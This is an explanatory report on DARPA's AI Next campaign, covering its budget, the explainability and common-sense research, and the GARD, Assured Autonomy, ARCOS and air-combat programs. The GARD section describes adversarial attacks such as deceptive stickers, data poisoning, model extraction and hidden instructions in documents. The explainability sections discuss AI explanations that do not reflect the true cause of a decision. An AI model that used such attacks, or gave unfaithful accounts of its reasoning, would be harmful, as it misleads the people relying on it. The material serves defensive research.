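# DARPA's AI Next campaign (2018) and the "third wave" of artificial intelligence

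## What was AI Next, and what did its $2 billion cover?

AI Next was an artificial intelligence research campaign that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced on 7 September 2018. DARPA grouped new and existing research under one name, with the aim of creating a "third wave" of AI, meaning machines that adapt to new situations, reason in context and explain their conclusions. DARPA put the campaign's cost at more than $2 billion. The agency's web page for the campaign, *AI Next Campaign*, now has a notice that the program is complete.

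DARPA is an agency of the US Department of Defense, which created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It funds research that has a high chance of failure but would bring large benefits if it worked. The internet and stealth technology both grew out of work it funded. The agency runs no laboratories itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), almost 100 program managers oversee a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, which goes mainly to companies, universities and other outside laboratories. A program manager usually stays three to five years and can invent a program, pick the teams, set milestones and end funding if the idea is not working. A DARPA "campaign" groups many such programs, each with its own budget and end date, which is one reason the $2 billion is hard to account for precisely.

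### The three waves

The idea of a third wave was about two years older than the campaign. The blog post *three waves of ai* (2016) describes a talk in which John Launchbury, who headed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, divided AI into three waves. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Arati Prabhakar from her time as DARPA's director, uses the same three categories. Launchbury explained the scheme at length in 2017 in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He rated each wave on four abilities: perceiving (taking in rich and subtle information from the world), learning, abstracting (carrying knowledge from one level or subject to another) and reasoning.

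In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules, and the computer works out what follows. Launchbury's example is TurboTax, the American tax software. Lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to one person's figures. Such a system reasons well within its narrow subject, but it doesn't learn and handles the physical world badly. DARPA saw this in 2004, when it challenged self-driving cars to cross about 150 miles of desert. None got further than eight miles, because their vision systems could not reliably tell a rock from a shadow. Five cars finished a year later, which Launchbury attributes mainly to machine learning.

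The second wave consists of statistical models that engineers train on large amounts of data. Face recognition is a typical use. A neural network starts with random calculations, compares its answer with the right one, adjusts the calculations a little, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times until it can tell one face from another. These systems perceive and learn well but hardly reason, and Launchbury called them "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." He showed a photograph of a panda that a vision system identified as a gibbon, with 99 percent certainty, after an engineer added a distortion too faint for people to notice. Deliberately altering an input so that a machine-learning system misreads it is called an adversarial attack.

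A third-wave system would build an explanatory model of whatever it was dealing with. Launchbury illustrates this with handwriting, which a second-wave program needs 50,000 or more examples to learn to read well. A program that models how a hand moves to form a 4 or a 9 can work out which movement best accounts for the mark on the page, and may need only one or two examples. Such a model would also let the system give reasons. It could call something a cat because it has ears, paws and fur, whereas a second-wave system can report only that "cat" was the most probable label.

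| | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave (rules) | Poor | None | None | Strong on narrow problems |
| Second wave (statistics) | Strong | Strong | None | Minimal |
| Third wave (hoped for) | Sees the world through a model | Improves the model over time | Perhaps a beginning | Uses the model to decide |

The waves are DARPA's own way of classifying AI research, and they overlap. Launchbury insisted that first-wave methods were still useful, and he expected the third wave to come from combining the first two. Descriptions of the third wave also varied. Launchbury called it "contextual adaptation," while Peter Highnam (2018), in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, summarized the three waves as describe, recognize and explain. Adapting to context and explaining are different abilities, since a machine might explain its answers well and still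 fail in unfamiliar situations. None of these accounts includes a test that would let an outsider tell whether the third wave had arrived.

### What DARPA announced

Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, announced AI Next in his closing remarks at D60, the agency's sixtieth-anniversary symposium in Maryland. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reports that he gave it three strategic aims: to center DARPA's AI work on contextual reasoning, to apply current and emerging AI to hard security problems, and to study the inner workings of present-day AI, partly so that engineers could guarantee how a system performs in military and safety-critical uses.

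Only the first of these is about the third wave. In a statement to the Senate the following March, Highnam, who led AI Next as deputy director, described the campaign as giving second-wave technology firmer foundations, applying it aggressively, and exploring the third wave (Highnam, 2019, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). A good part of AI Next was an effort to make ordinary machine learning fit for military use.

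DARPA divided the technical work into five areas:

- New capabilities: using AI in DARPA's other research, from the analysis of cyberattacks to the control of prosthetic limbs, and automating slow Pentagon procedures.
- Robust AI: finding out, by theory and experiment, how AI systems fail, so that forces in the field can rely on them.
- Adversarial AI: protecting machine learning against deceptive inputs, corrupted training data and attacks on the software itself, the concern of the later GARD program.
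- High-performance AI: getting more computation out of less electricity, and cutting the amount of labeled data that training requires.
- Next-generation AI: new algorithms that explain their actions and reason with common sense, the territory of two programs, Explainable AI (XAI) and Machine Common Sense.

In the campaign's press release, DARPA (2018) set time targets for two practical goals: vetting a person for a security clearance in a week and accrediting a software system (approving it for operational use) in a day. A month later, Highnam listed both in his slides among problems meant to inspire researchers, along with designing computer chips ten times faster and bridging a break in the spinal cord.

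These were loose commitments. The press release listed them only as things the campaign "may include," and the later campaign page names the two tasks without any deadline. The goals with deadlines also had little to do with the third wave. They belonged to the first of the five areas, where DARPA meant to use AI that already existed. Highnam told the Senate that automating accreditation "with known AI and other technologies now appears possible."

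### Where the $2 billion figure comes from

In the press release, DARPA promised a "multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs." Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Walker spoke the same day of a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of the agency's AI investments. Highnam later told a defense industry conference that the campaign had been about $400 million a year, according to Lamar Johnson of the news site MeriTalk.

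"Almost" and "more than" $2 billion look like two roundings of the same plan. Five years at $400 million comes to $2 billion. The Pentagon put DARPA's AI request for fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, at $409 million. That figure appears among the written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the record of a March 2019 hearing. Five years at that rate would come to $2.05 billion.

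DARPA's budget for fiscal 2019 was $3.4 billion, so $400 million is about 12 percent of it. That is a large commitment to one field, but it is much smaller than the $2 billion in additional spending that a reader might have inferred from the headline.

### How much of it was new money?

The $2 billion covered "new and existing programs." XAI had been running since 2017, while Machine Common Sense began in October 2018, the month after the announcement. Highnam called AI Next "simply a continuing part" of DARPA's historic investment in AI.

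The best public evidence is DARPA's March 2019 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). It includes a line for "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis," which paid for XAI and several related programs. The line was $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 and $96.9 million in 2019, when Congress added $25 million for AI. DARPA requested $161.2 million for 2020 and planned further increases, to $188.9 million in 2024.

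A narrow estimate of the new money compares DARPA's 2020 request with its earlier plan for that year. DARPA asked for $65.6 million more than it had planned for the wider budget heading that contains the AI line, and gave new AI programs as the reason. That increase is 16 percent of the $409 million. A broader estimate covers all five years from 2020 to 2024, when the AI line adds up to about $869 million. At its 2018 level, the line would have come to $346 million, so the planned growth is about $523 million, or about a quarter of $2 billion.

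Between a sixth and a quarter is therefore a fair guess at the new share, but only a guess. Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted other AI increases and new projects outside DARPA's main AI portfolio, which would push the share up. But other AI work was ending. Funding for a contest in which radios used AI to share the airwaves, which came from a different budget line, fell from $25.2 million in 2019 to $2 million in the 2020 request. DARPA's programs last only a few years, so a new program often uses money freed by an old one. The agency's total budget had hardly changed in real terms since 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service, so unless it rose, more money for AI meant less for other work.

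The public record does not allow much more precision. After the 2019 hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich complained that the Pentagon had no separate budget line for AI and that the money was scattered under general titles. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, agreed that better visibility was necessary, but according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's record, he also said that the department's total for AI was classified. AIwire (2019) reported that the White House's first count of federal AI research, published that September, had no figures for DARPA or the Defense Department.

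For *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, a Bloomberg Government analysis, Chris Cornillie searched the Pentagon's request for five terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network." He found $506 million for DARPA, nearly $100 million above the official number. The total depended heavily on the search terms. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" almost doubled his figure for the whole Pentagon, from $4 billion to $7.9 billion. Cornillie also found more than 70 Pentagon research activities that had no recognizable AI component in the 2019 request but had one on paper by 2020. He allowed that some of these might be real additions of AI to older projects, and he did not single out DARPA. Still, the same kind of relabeling could inflate any total that includes "existing programs."

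DARPA did not say in its announcement how the $2 billion was divided between new and existing work, or among the five areas. The agency's pages on the finished campaign repeat the $2 billion figure and give no final total. The numbers here for 2020 and after are requests and plans, so it is unclear how much DARPA spent under the AI Next name.

### Eighty programs or fifty?

The program counts have a similar problem. In the press release, DARPA counted more than 20 programs advancing the state of the art in AI and more than 60 applying AI in some way. Walker told the symposium that 80 of the agency's 250 programs, or 32 percent, were AI-related. The total had barely changed by March 2019, when Highnam counted more than 24 programs in the first group and more than 55 in the second, though he still wrote "more than 60" elsewhere in the same statement.

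A later page, DARPA's *AI Next*, describes the campaign as "some 50 new and existing programs." It does not list them or account for the other 30. The 50 may be the programs that advance AI plus those where AI was a main component, leaving out programs that used it less. DARPA may also have counted at a different date.

A narrower count than Walker's fits the budget figures better. Spread over 80 programs, $400 million a year is $5 million each. The average DARPA program cost more than twice that (250 programs shared $3.4 billion), and DARPA wanted $26 million for XAI alone in 2020. DARPA also listed the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a drive to reinvent microelectronics, among the work that applied AI, and Highnam's slides put that initiative at $1.5 billion. The $2 billion could hardly have covered all of it as well as the $869 million in the main AI line. Either the campaign total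 included only the AI portion of many programs, or it left many programs out. "A third of DARPA's programs" and "12 percent of DARPA's budget" can both accurately describe the agency's AI work in 2019, though they give very different impressions of its size.

### AI Exploration, the fast route

Most DARPA research starts with a public call for proposals, and a successful team typically waits six to nine months for its contract. By July 2019 the agency had issued ten of these calls for AI programs. It also had a second route, AI Exploration (AIE), for ideas too uncertain to justify a full program. It had announced AIE in July 2018, two months before the campaign.

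*DARPA's 'AI Next' Program Bearing Fruit*, a *National Defense* article based on a July 2019 meeting between Highnam and reporters, explains the procedure. DARPA posts a topic on its website, and researchers have 30 days to reply. DARPA makes its awards within 60 days of that deadline, so a team can start work within 90 days of the posting. DARPA moves this fast by using an "other transaction," a form of agreement outside the usual procurement rules that Congress first allowed it to use in 1989. Each award is worth up to $1 million. The team then has 18 months, or at most two years, to find out whether the idea is feasible, and what it learns about the risks helps DARPA decide whether to start a larger program.

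The agency kept to its timetable. Highnam told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers that DARPA had made 48 awards worth $45 million, taking an average of under 90 days from announcement to award. The awards averaged about $940,000 each, close to the ceiling. By July the total had reached about $50 million, and in August DARPA renewed the scheme. Topics included building physics and social science into AI. Highnam thought the speed suited universities in particular, because a master's student could help write a proposal, get the money and do the research before graduating.

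AIE accounted for about 2.5 percent of AI Next's $2 billion by that point. Highnam told the reporters that DARPA was making the exploration awards because "we don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet." DARPA had opened full programs for the parts it could already name, explanation and common sense. Highnam also considered the second wave unfinished, and did not think anyone could yet rely on a second-wave system by itself where safety was at stake.

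## Did the research on explanation and common sense succeed?

The research succeeded only in part. Researchers in DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) showed that explanations can help people understand and use an AI system, but how much they help depends on the task, the person and how the explanation is presented. The program did not settle how to tell a true explanation from a merely convincing one. Machine Common Sense is harder to judge because DARPA does not appear to have published the program's final scores.

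XAI was the older of the two programs. DARPA planned it in 2015, research began in May 2017, and the agency later folded it into AI Next. Eleven teams built AI systems that could explain themselves, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The systems were meant for people who have to act on their output, such as intelligence analysts or drone operators. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning (2017), who had created the program and was managing it at the time, listed the questions that such users should be able to ask, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

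### Three routes to an explanation

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were usually the most accurate systems and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easy to follow but less accurate. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three ways the teams tried to achieve both.

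Deep explanation means changing a neural network so that it produces reasons along with its answers. The defense contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons in an image-recognition network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons were active when the network labeled a picture, the system could report that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

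Interpretable models have a structure that people can read from the start. In a decision tree, for example, a user can follow the branches that led to the answer. To recognize what people were doing in cooking videos, a team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used a family of models that includes decision trees.

Model induction leaves the original system unchanged and fits a simpler model to its behavior. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, tried this on software that detects pedestrians in images. The team added or removed one feature at a time, recorded how the detector responded, and built a model of cause and effect from the results. A model like this might show that the detector would have spotted a pedestrian in brighter clothes. The model is an approximation, though, and its explanation of the detector's behavior can be wrong.

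### How the teams tested explanations

DARPA set two kinds of test problem. In data analysis, software searches a huge collection of video, images and text and flags items of interest, such as two trucks being loaded. Many of the flags are false alarms, so an analyst has to decide which to report. In autonomy, an operator sends drones or other machines on simulated missions, reviews an explanation of what they did, and decides which tasks to give them next time. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

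Gunning and Aha argued that nobody could score an explanation without testing it on people. The teams therefore measured four things:

- Satisfaction: whether users found the explanation clear and useful.
- Mental model: whether users understood the system well enough to predict what it would do.
- Performance: whether users did their own task better.
- Appropriate trust: whether users relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

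The evaluation plan compared the same system with full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, along with a standard system that could not produce any. Comparing full explanations with none isolates their effect. Comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether making the AI explainable reduced its accuracy.

DARPA had also planned to give every team one of two common problems in the final phase, but decided it would learn more from a wider range. As a result, there is no ranking of the three routes, since a success with radiologists cannot be compared directly with a success with video-game players.

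### One experiment in detail

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a study at Oregon State University, tested 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent (a program that had learned by trial and error) play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

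One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculation. Another saw "reward bars." For each possible action *a* in a game state *s*, the agent estimated the total future score, written Q(*s*, *a*). The researchers had trained it to build that number from six parts:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Q₁(*s*, *a*) + Q₂(*s*, *a*) + … + Q₆(*s*, *a*)

Each part had its own bar and covered one source of points, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The agent always picked the action with the highest total, so the bars showed the real basis of its choice. A third group saw both kinds of explanation and a fourth saw neither.

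At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). A gap this large would turn up about once in 200 such experiments if the explanations had no effect. Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also spotted a real flaw: the agent expected to lose points for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy.

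The predictions were less encouraging, and no group improved with practice. When the agent made a choice that people found counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Being able to describe the agent did not reliably help people predict its choices, which an operator needs to do when deciding whether to hand over a task.

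The same laboratory later got better results by changing how people used the explanations. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested a routine based on the US Army's after-action review, in which a unit goes over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. People who followed the routine reported an average of 13.2 problems with a game-playing agent, compared with 6.3 for people given the same explanations but no routine. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The team concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of teaching.

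Doctors predicted a neural network's decisions fairly well in a small study at Rutgers University. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, asked seven radiology residents and a medical student to predict how the network would classify chest X-rays. They explained each case with saliency maps and four well-chosen examples of the network's earlier decisions. On average, the participants were right on six of eight images. The network misclassified about half of the images, so someone who diagnosed every image correctly and assumed the network would do the same would have scored only four. But nobody made predictions without the explanations, so the study cannot show how much they helped.

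### The program's own verdict

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the program as it ended. They had managed or evaluated it, so their account is not independent, but it is fairly candid. They considered the importance of careful user studies one of the program's main lessons. About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, roughly 10,800 of them without a researcher guiding them.

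They also found evidence against DARPA's original assumption that making a system explainable would reduce its accuracy, since it sometimes made the system more accurate. The slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Matt Turek, who took over the program in 2019, give an example from the University of California, Berkeley. A technique called Guided Zoom checks whether an image classifier relies on the same kind of evidence it used in training. It raised accuracy slightly, from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

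Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, according to Turek. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting explanations could also make people perform worse. In a self-driving car study, letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

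The psychology team failed to build the computational model of how explanation works that DARPA had asked for, and produced descriptive models instead. In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues called the computational model "a bridge too far." They also concluded that no single explanation method suited everyone, and that a system able to tailor its explanations to each kind of user was still well out of reach.

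### Brittle agents and stubborn beliefs

Charles River Analytics found that some decisions had no useful explanation. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent the team trained to play Amidar, a 1980s game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers wanted to know whether it would have turned without the enemy there, but they could not get consistent answers.

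The researchers eventually suspected the agent rather than their explanation software. When they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's score fell sharply, even though the game was no harder. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing them. The researchers compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so. Their failed attempt at explanation still exposed a weakness that the agent's high scores had hidden.

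For its final user study, the team paired experienced StarCraft 2 players with an AI helper it had rigged to fail in about a third of the rounds. One hidden rule made the helper stop attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players understood the helper better and scored higher after they saw explanations. Some learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left corner. The team found no significant improvement without explanations.

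But wrong ideas about the helper were hard to change. Some players dismissed it after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many treated the helper like a person, and one said it was "scared of the big enemies." Guided practice and sharply contrasting examples helped to correct these beliefs. The researchers had a large advantage because they had planted the failures and knew the right explanation in advance, which nobody does with most real systems.

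### Is a convincing explanation a true one?

The main objection to XAI is that an explanation can satisfy a user without describing what caused the decision, and there is no answer key to check it against. Researchers call an explanation "plausible" if it sounds convincing and "faithful" if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. Satisfaction ratings reflect plausibility. Asking users to predict the system's behavior is a better check, because a false explanation should eventually lead them to a wrong prediction.

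Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised the objection with Turek at a public event, saying that a language model can explain its answer but that the explanation often has nothing to do with the actual cause (CSIS transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). Turek replied that people are "post hoc explainers as well" who make up explanations after the fact. Allen agreed, and recalled experiments in which electrical stimulation of the brain made people's noses itch. When asked why they had scratched, they blamed something like a gust of wind.

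Turek's comparison is fair up to a point, since it would be odd to demand perfect self-knowledge from a machine when no person has it. But in the nose experiment, someone gave a sincere but false explanation, which is the problem the objection is about. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, and as the StarCraft players show, that experience can badly mislead them about machines. Turek himself said that people's insight into themselves falls short of what DARPA wants from AI, and that a lot of work remained.

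A better response is to test explanations against behavior. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten models by asking each to propose a change to the input that would alter its answer, then checking whether the answer changes.

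Some of the results are encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, and found that their explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behavior. These explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. The study also found significant room for improvement, and a model whose explanations are usually faithful may still give a false one in an important case.

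Judgments of the wider field of explainable AI have become harsher. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 that had tested explanations on people. DARPA's insistence on user studies was unusual in comparison, and it looks wise.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque systems to ordinary users after the fact. They argue that an explanation people can follow leaves out or distorts what the system does, while a complete one is too complicated to use. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and its explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. They propose that experts verify a system's results instead,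 much as doctors relied on clinical trials of acetaminophen without fully understanding how it worked.

I find the dilemma real but overstated.

The reward bars at Oregon State were both simple and exact, but they described a small agent in a small game, and a large language model would probably be harder to explain. The paper also blames DARPA for making after-the-fact explanation the dominant approach, which is only partly fair, since interpretable models were one of the program's three approaches.

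### Machine Common Sense

Machine Common Sense was a four-year program to give machines the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) gives these examples: an elephant won't fit through a doorway, and people walking into a restaurant are probably hungry.

The program had two strands, which DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* compares to a child and a research librarian. Teams in the first strand built systems that learned from experience about objects, places and "agents," meaning people or anything else that acts with a purpose. Teams in the second built a store of everyday knowledge, partly by having software read the web, and tested it with questions.

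To test the childlike systems, DARPA turned to psychologists who study babies. David Moore explains in *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* that the evaluation team built controlled experiments from methods psychologists have developed since the 1960s. Babies can't answer questions, so many of these methods measure how long they look at something. They tend to look longer at events that surprise them.

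In a classic experiment, a baby watches a hand reach several times for a toy bear on the left and ignore a ball on the right. The experimenter then swaps the toys, and the hand reaches either left for the ball or right for the bear. Babies tend to look longer when the hand takes the ball, even though they have seen it move that way before. This suggests they understood that the bear was the goal. In a machine version, the system is shown both endings and rates how unexpected each one is. A system that has learned only the path of the hand will rate the reach to the right as more unexpected, and will fail.

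Moore's talk, which he called a post-mortem of the program, covered weaknesses in current AI that these tests had revealed, but its published summary gives no scores. DARPA (2022) did report that robots trained only in simulation had become better at skills such as grasping objects and adapting to obstacles. That is useful progress, but a robot can get better at grasping without understanding what a baby understands about objects or people.

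Language models have since overtaken much of the librarian strand. Like that work, they learn by reading the web, but they need no separate store of facts, and they now do well on many written tests of everyday knowledge. The childlike strand is less settled. Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, a podcast episode with Moore, describes language-model tools as lacking a baby's ability to handle new situations without words or further training. Models have improved quickly since the program ended, but there appear to be no public scores for the latest ones on DARPA's infant tests.

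## Did AI Next make machine learning more reliable, and where was it used?

AI Next produced shared tools for testing machine learning. DARPA-funded teams also showed safeguards working on real vehicles, and AI flew a real fighter jet. But the results DARPA has publicized are mostly demonstrations, with few measurements of how much more reliable the technology became. The two practical targets from 2018 were approving software in a day and vetting people for security clearances in a week. In 2025, the Pentagon was still far from meeting the first, and DARPA does not appear to have reported any result on the second.

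Discussing AI's reliability with reporters in May 2019, Highnam said engineers had no established practice, comparable to software engineering, for building AI systems (Defense Writers Group, 2019). He compared using a system outside the conditions it was trained for to prescribing a drug for something other than its approved use. Either may still work, but the original tests are no longer a good guide.

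### How an adversarial attack works

Someone can also change the conditions deliberately to make a system fail. At the CSIS event in 2024, Turek described a sticker that makes a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Another sticker might make it classify a tank as a school bus.

An attacker can leave a trained neural network as it is and adjust the image instead, step by step, until the network gives a wrong answer. If *f*(*x*) is the label that the system gives to an image *x*, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

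*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*)

while a person would see no important difference. With a sticker, the attacker changes only a small area but can change it completely. The pattern also has to work on a real object, in front of a real camera. Turek said that attackers can sometimes design such a sticker if they know the algorithm. According to DARPA's *GARD*, newer attacks need less and less knowledge of the system.

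Fooling a finished system this way is called evasion. Attackers can also corrupt the training data (poisoning), copy a model by studying its answers (extraction), or work out private facts about its training data (inference).

### What GARD built

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, was DARPA's program on defenses against these attacks. Most existing defenses worked only against particular attacks, so an attacker could switch to another. DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defenses that worked against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests. The researchers released four resources that anyone can use:

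- Armory, a testbed where researchers run a defense against known attacks and vary the scenario to see whether the result holds up.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses, which Armory uses.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool systems that detect objects.
- A self-study collection from Google Research, with "test dummies" that represent common approaches to defense.

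A shared testbed is useful because a defense can look strong when its inventors have tried only weak attacks on it. DARPA (2021) wanted ART to become a standard tool for the field. IBM started ART in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat's *When is ART useful*. IBM developed it further with GARD's support. Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the program "made it better."

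Some of GARD's work reached the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the department adopt AI. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports the handover, along with a budget request of $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the program ended. Turek did not specify which tools the office received. One likely result is HEART, a selection of ART's tools in the CDAO's software for testing AI. Pentagon testers can use it to attack a model before anyone relies on it.

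Turek called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art," which only compares them with other defenses, and all of them might still be weak. DARPA's summary of the program lists the tools but gives no test scores, such as how often a system still answered correctly under attack, so it is hard to judge how close GARD came to the guarantee in its name.

It is also unclear how well the defenses would work in 2026. GARD's public materials deal largely with software that classifies images or detects objects. Many attacks on today's language models work differently, for example by hiding instructions in a document the model reads. A defense against stickers would do little to stop such attacks. GARD's testing tools may be its most lasting contribution, because engineers can add new attacks as they appear.

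### Mathematical guarantees for aircraft

A machine-learning system can also fail without an attacker. Walker told the Defense Writers Group that testing an autonomous system in the usual way would take an "almost infinite" number of test points. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program looked for mathematical guarantees that would cover whole ranges of situations. In *Defense Innovation and Research*, a statement to the Senate, Highnam (2021) called the program a representative example of AI Next.

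Turek's example of its success was a machine-learning system for avoiding other aircraft, which researchers installed and tested in a real aircraft. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a paper listed on the program's website, explains why engineers might want such a system. The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems makes decisions using huge tables of numbers, which take up a lot of storage on a small drone. A neural network can approximate such a table in much less space, and it performed about as well in simulations. But simulations cover only some possible situations, and the network might give dangerous advice in others.

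Formal verification is a way to close that gap. Engineers choose a range of situations *R*, such as every angle and speed at which another aircraft might approach within a certain distance. They also define a set of safe responses *S*. Software then tries to prove that

*f*(*x*) is in *S* for every *x* in *R*,

where *f*(*x*) is the network's response to situation *x*. If the statement is false, the software may find a situation that breaks it. Cofer (2023) gives an example from a check of a collision-avoidance network, in which the aircraft failed to turn away from another one at the minimum distance.

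A proof of this kind covers only the situations in *R* and assumes that the network receives accurate information. If a camera or radar reports the wrong distance, the network can choose an action that is safe at the reported distance but not at the actual one. The program's teams therefore also built monitors that check a system while it operates and switch it to a safe response when they detect a possible problem.

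DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests of this approach after the first 18 months. On a small aircraft taxiing at an airfield, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera's view, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Another team proved mathematical properties of the software in an off-road military vehicle, which used laser measurements to tell the ground from obstacles. A monitor measured how far the real system departed from the model used in the proof. A third project used an underwater vehicle to do in one mission work that would normally take several.

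The results are encouraging, but DARPA gave no failure rates, and the program's manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. In his statement to the Senate 15 months later, Highnam still described the same taxiing tests as "early signs of progress." The later flight test was a step forward, but Highnam had told reporters in 2019 that the guarantees would apply only within a certain operating range, though a wider one than a conventional control system's.

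### Software approval in a day, clearances in a week

The DARPA program closest to the software target was Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS). According to DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, certifying military software is slow partly because evaluators must recheck a component in every system that uses it. GE (2022), which led a $10.5 million ARCOS project, reported that recertifying even modest code changes could take a year and cost $5 million.

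ARCOS teams worked on software that evaluates the evidence automatically. For instance, a program's files can include a mathematical proof about its behavior, which a tool can check far faster than a person could. According to *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (Judson, 2024), Benjamin Bishop, a DARPA official who helps move its research into use, considered the method viable by June 2024. Some large technology companies were already using such tools. Bishop was less sure that the whole Pentagon could adopt them, and wanted versions that people without PhDs could use.

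The ARCOS tools are now public, but Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* gives no figure for the time they save. Waterman (2025) reported that software approval still took "months or years" in April 2025, when the Pentagon's acting chief information officer announced a new fast-track process that would use AI. DARPA had set its one-day target more than six years earlier.

The target was partly outside DARPA's control. The agency can build a faster way to check software, but other Pentagon officials decide what evidence they will accept, so faster checking in a research project would not by itself have shortened a contractor's wait for approval.

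There is even less to report about clearances. Highnam discussed automated software approval in the 2019 Senate statement but did not mention clearances. The 2021 statement mentioned only "critical DoD business processes" and named neither task. DARPA later planned an application that would use language models to help small companies apply for facility clearances, which allow a company to do classified work. It had seen companies misread the forms and fill them out incorrectly. Help with those forms might save time, but it is a different task from investigating a person's background in a week.

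### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA began in 2019, was a much more visible use of machine learning. DARPA chose dogfighting, or close combat between aircraft, to study whether pilots could trust AI in combat. Earlier aircraft automation generally followed rules that engineers had written for predictable situations, but FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* explains that a dogfight has too many possibilities for such rules.

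In August 2020, AI programs fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The conditions favored the AI. It received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors can't provide, and the pilot was flying a simulator, without the physical strain of a real fight. The only weapons were guns. The program had learned to maneuver extremely well in a simplified fight, but the result didn't establish that it was ready for a real one.

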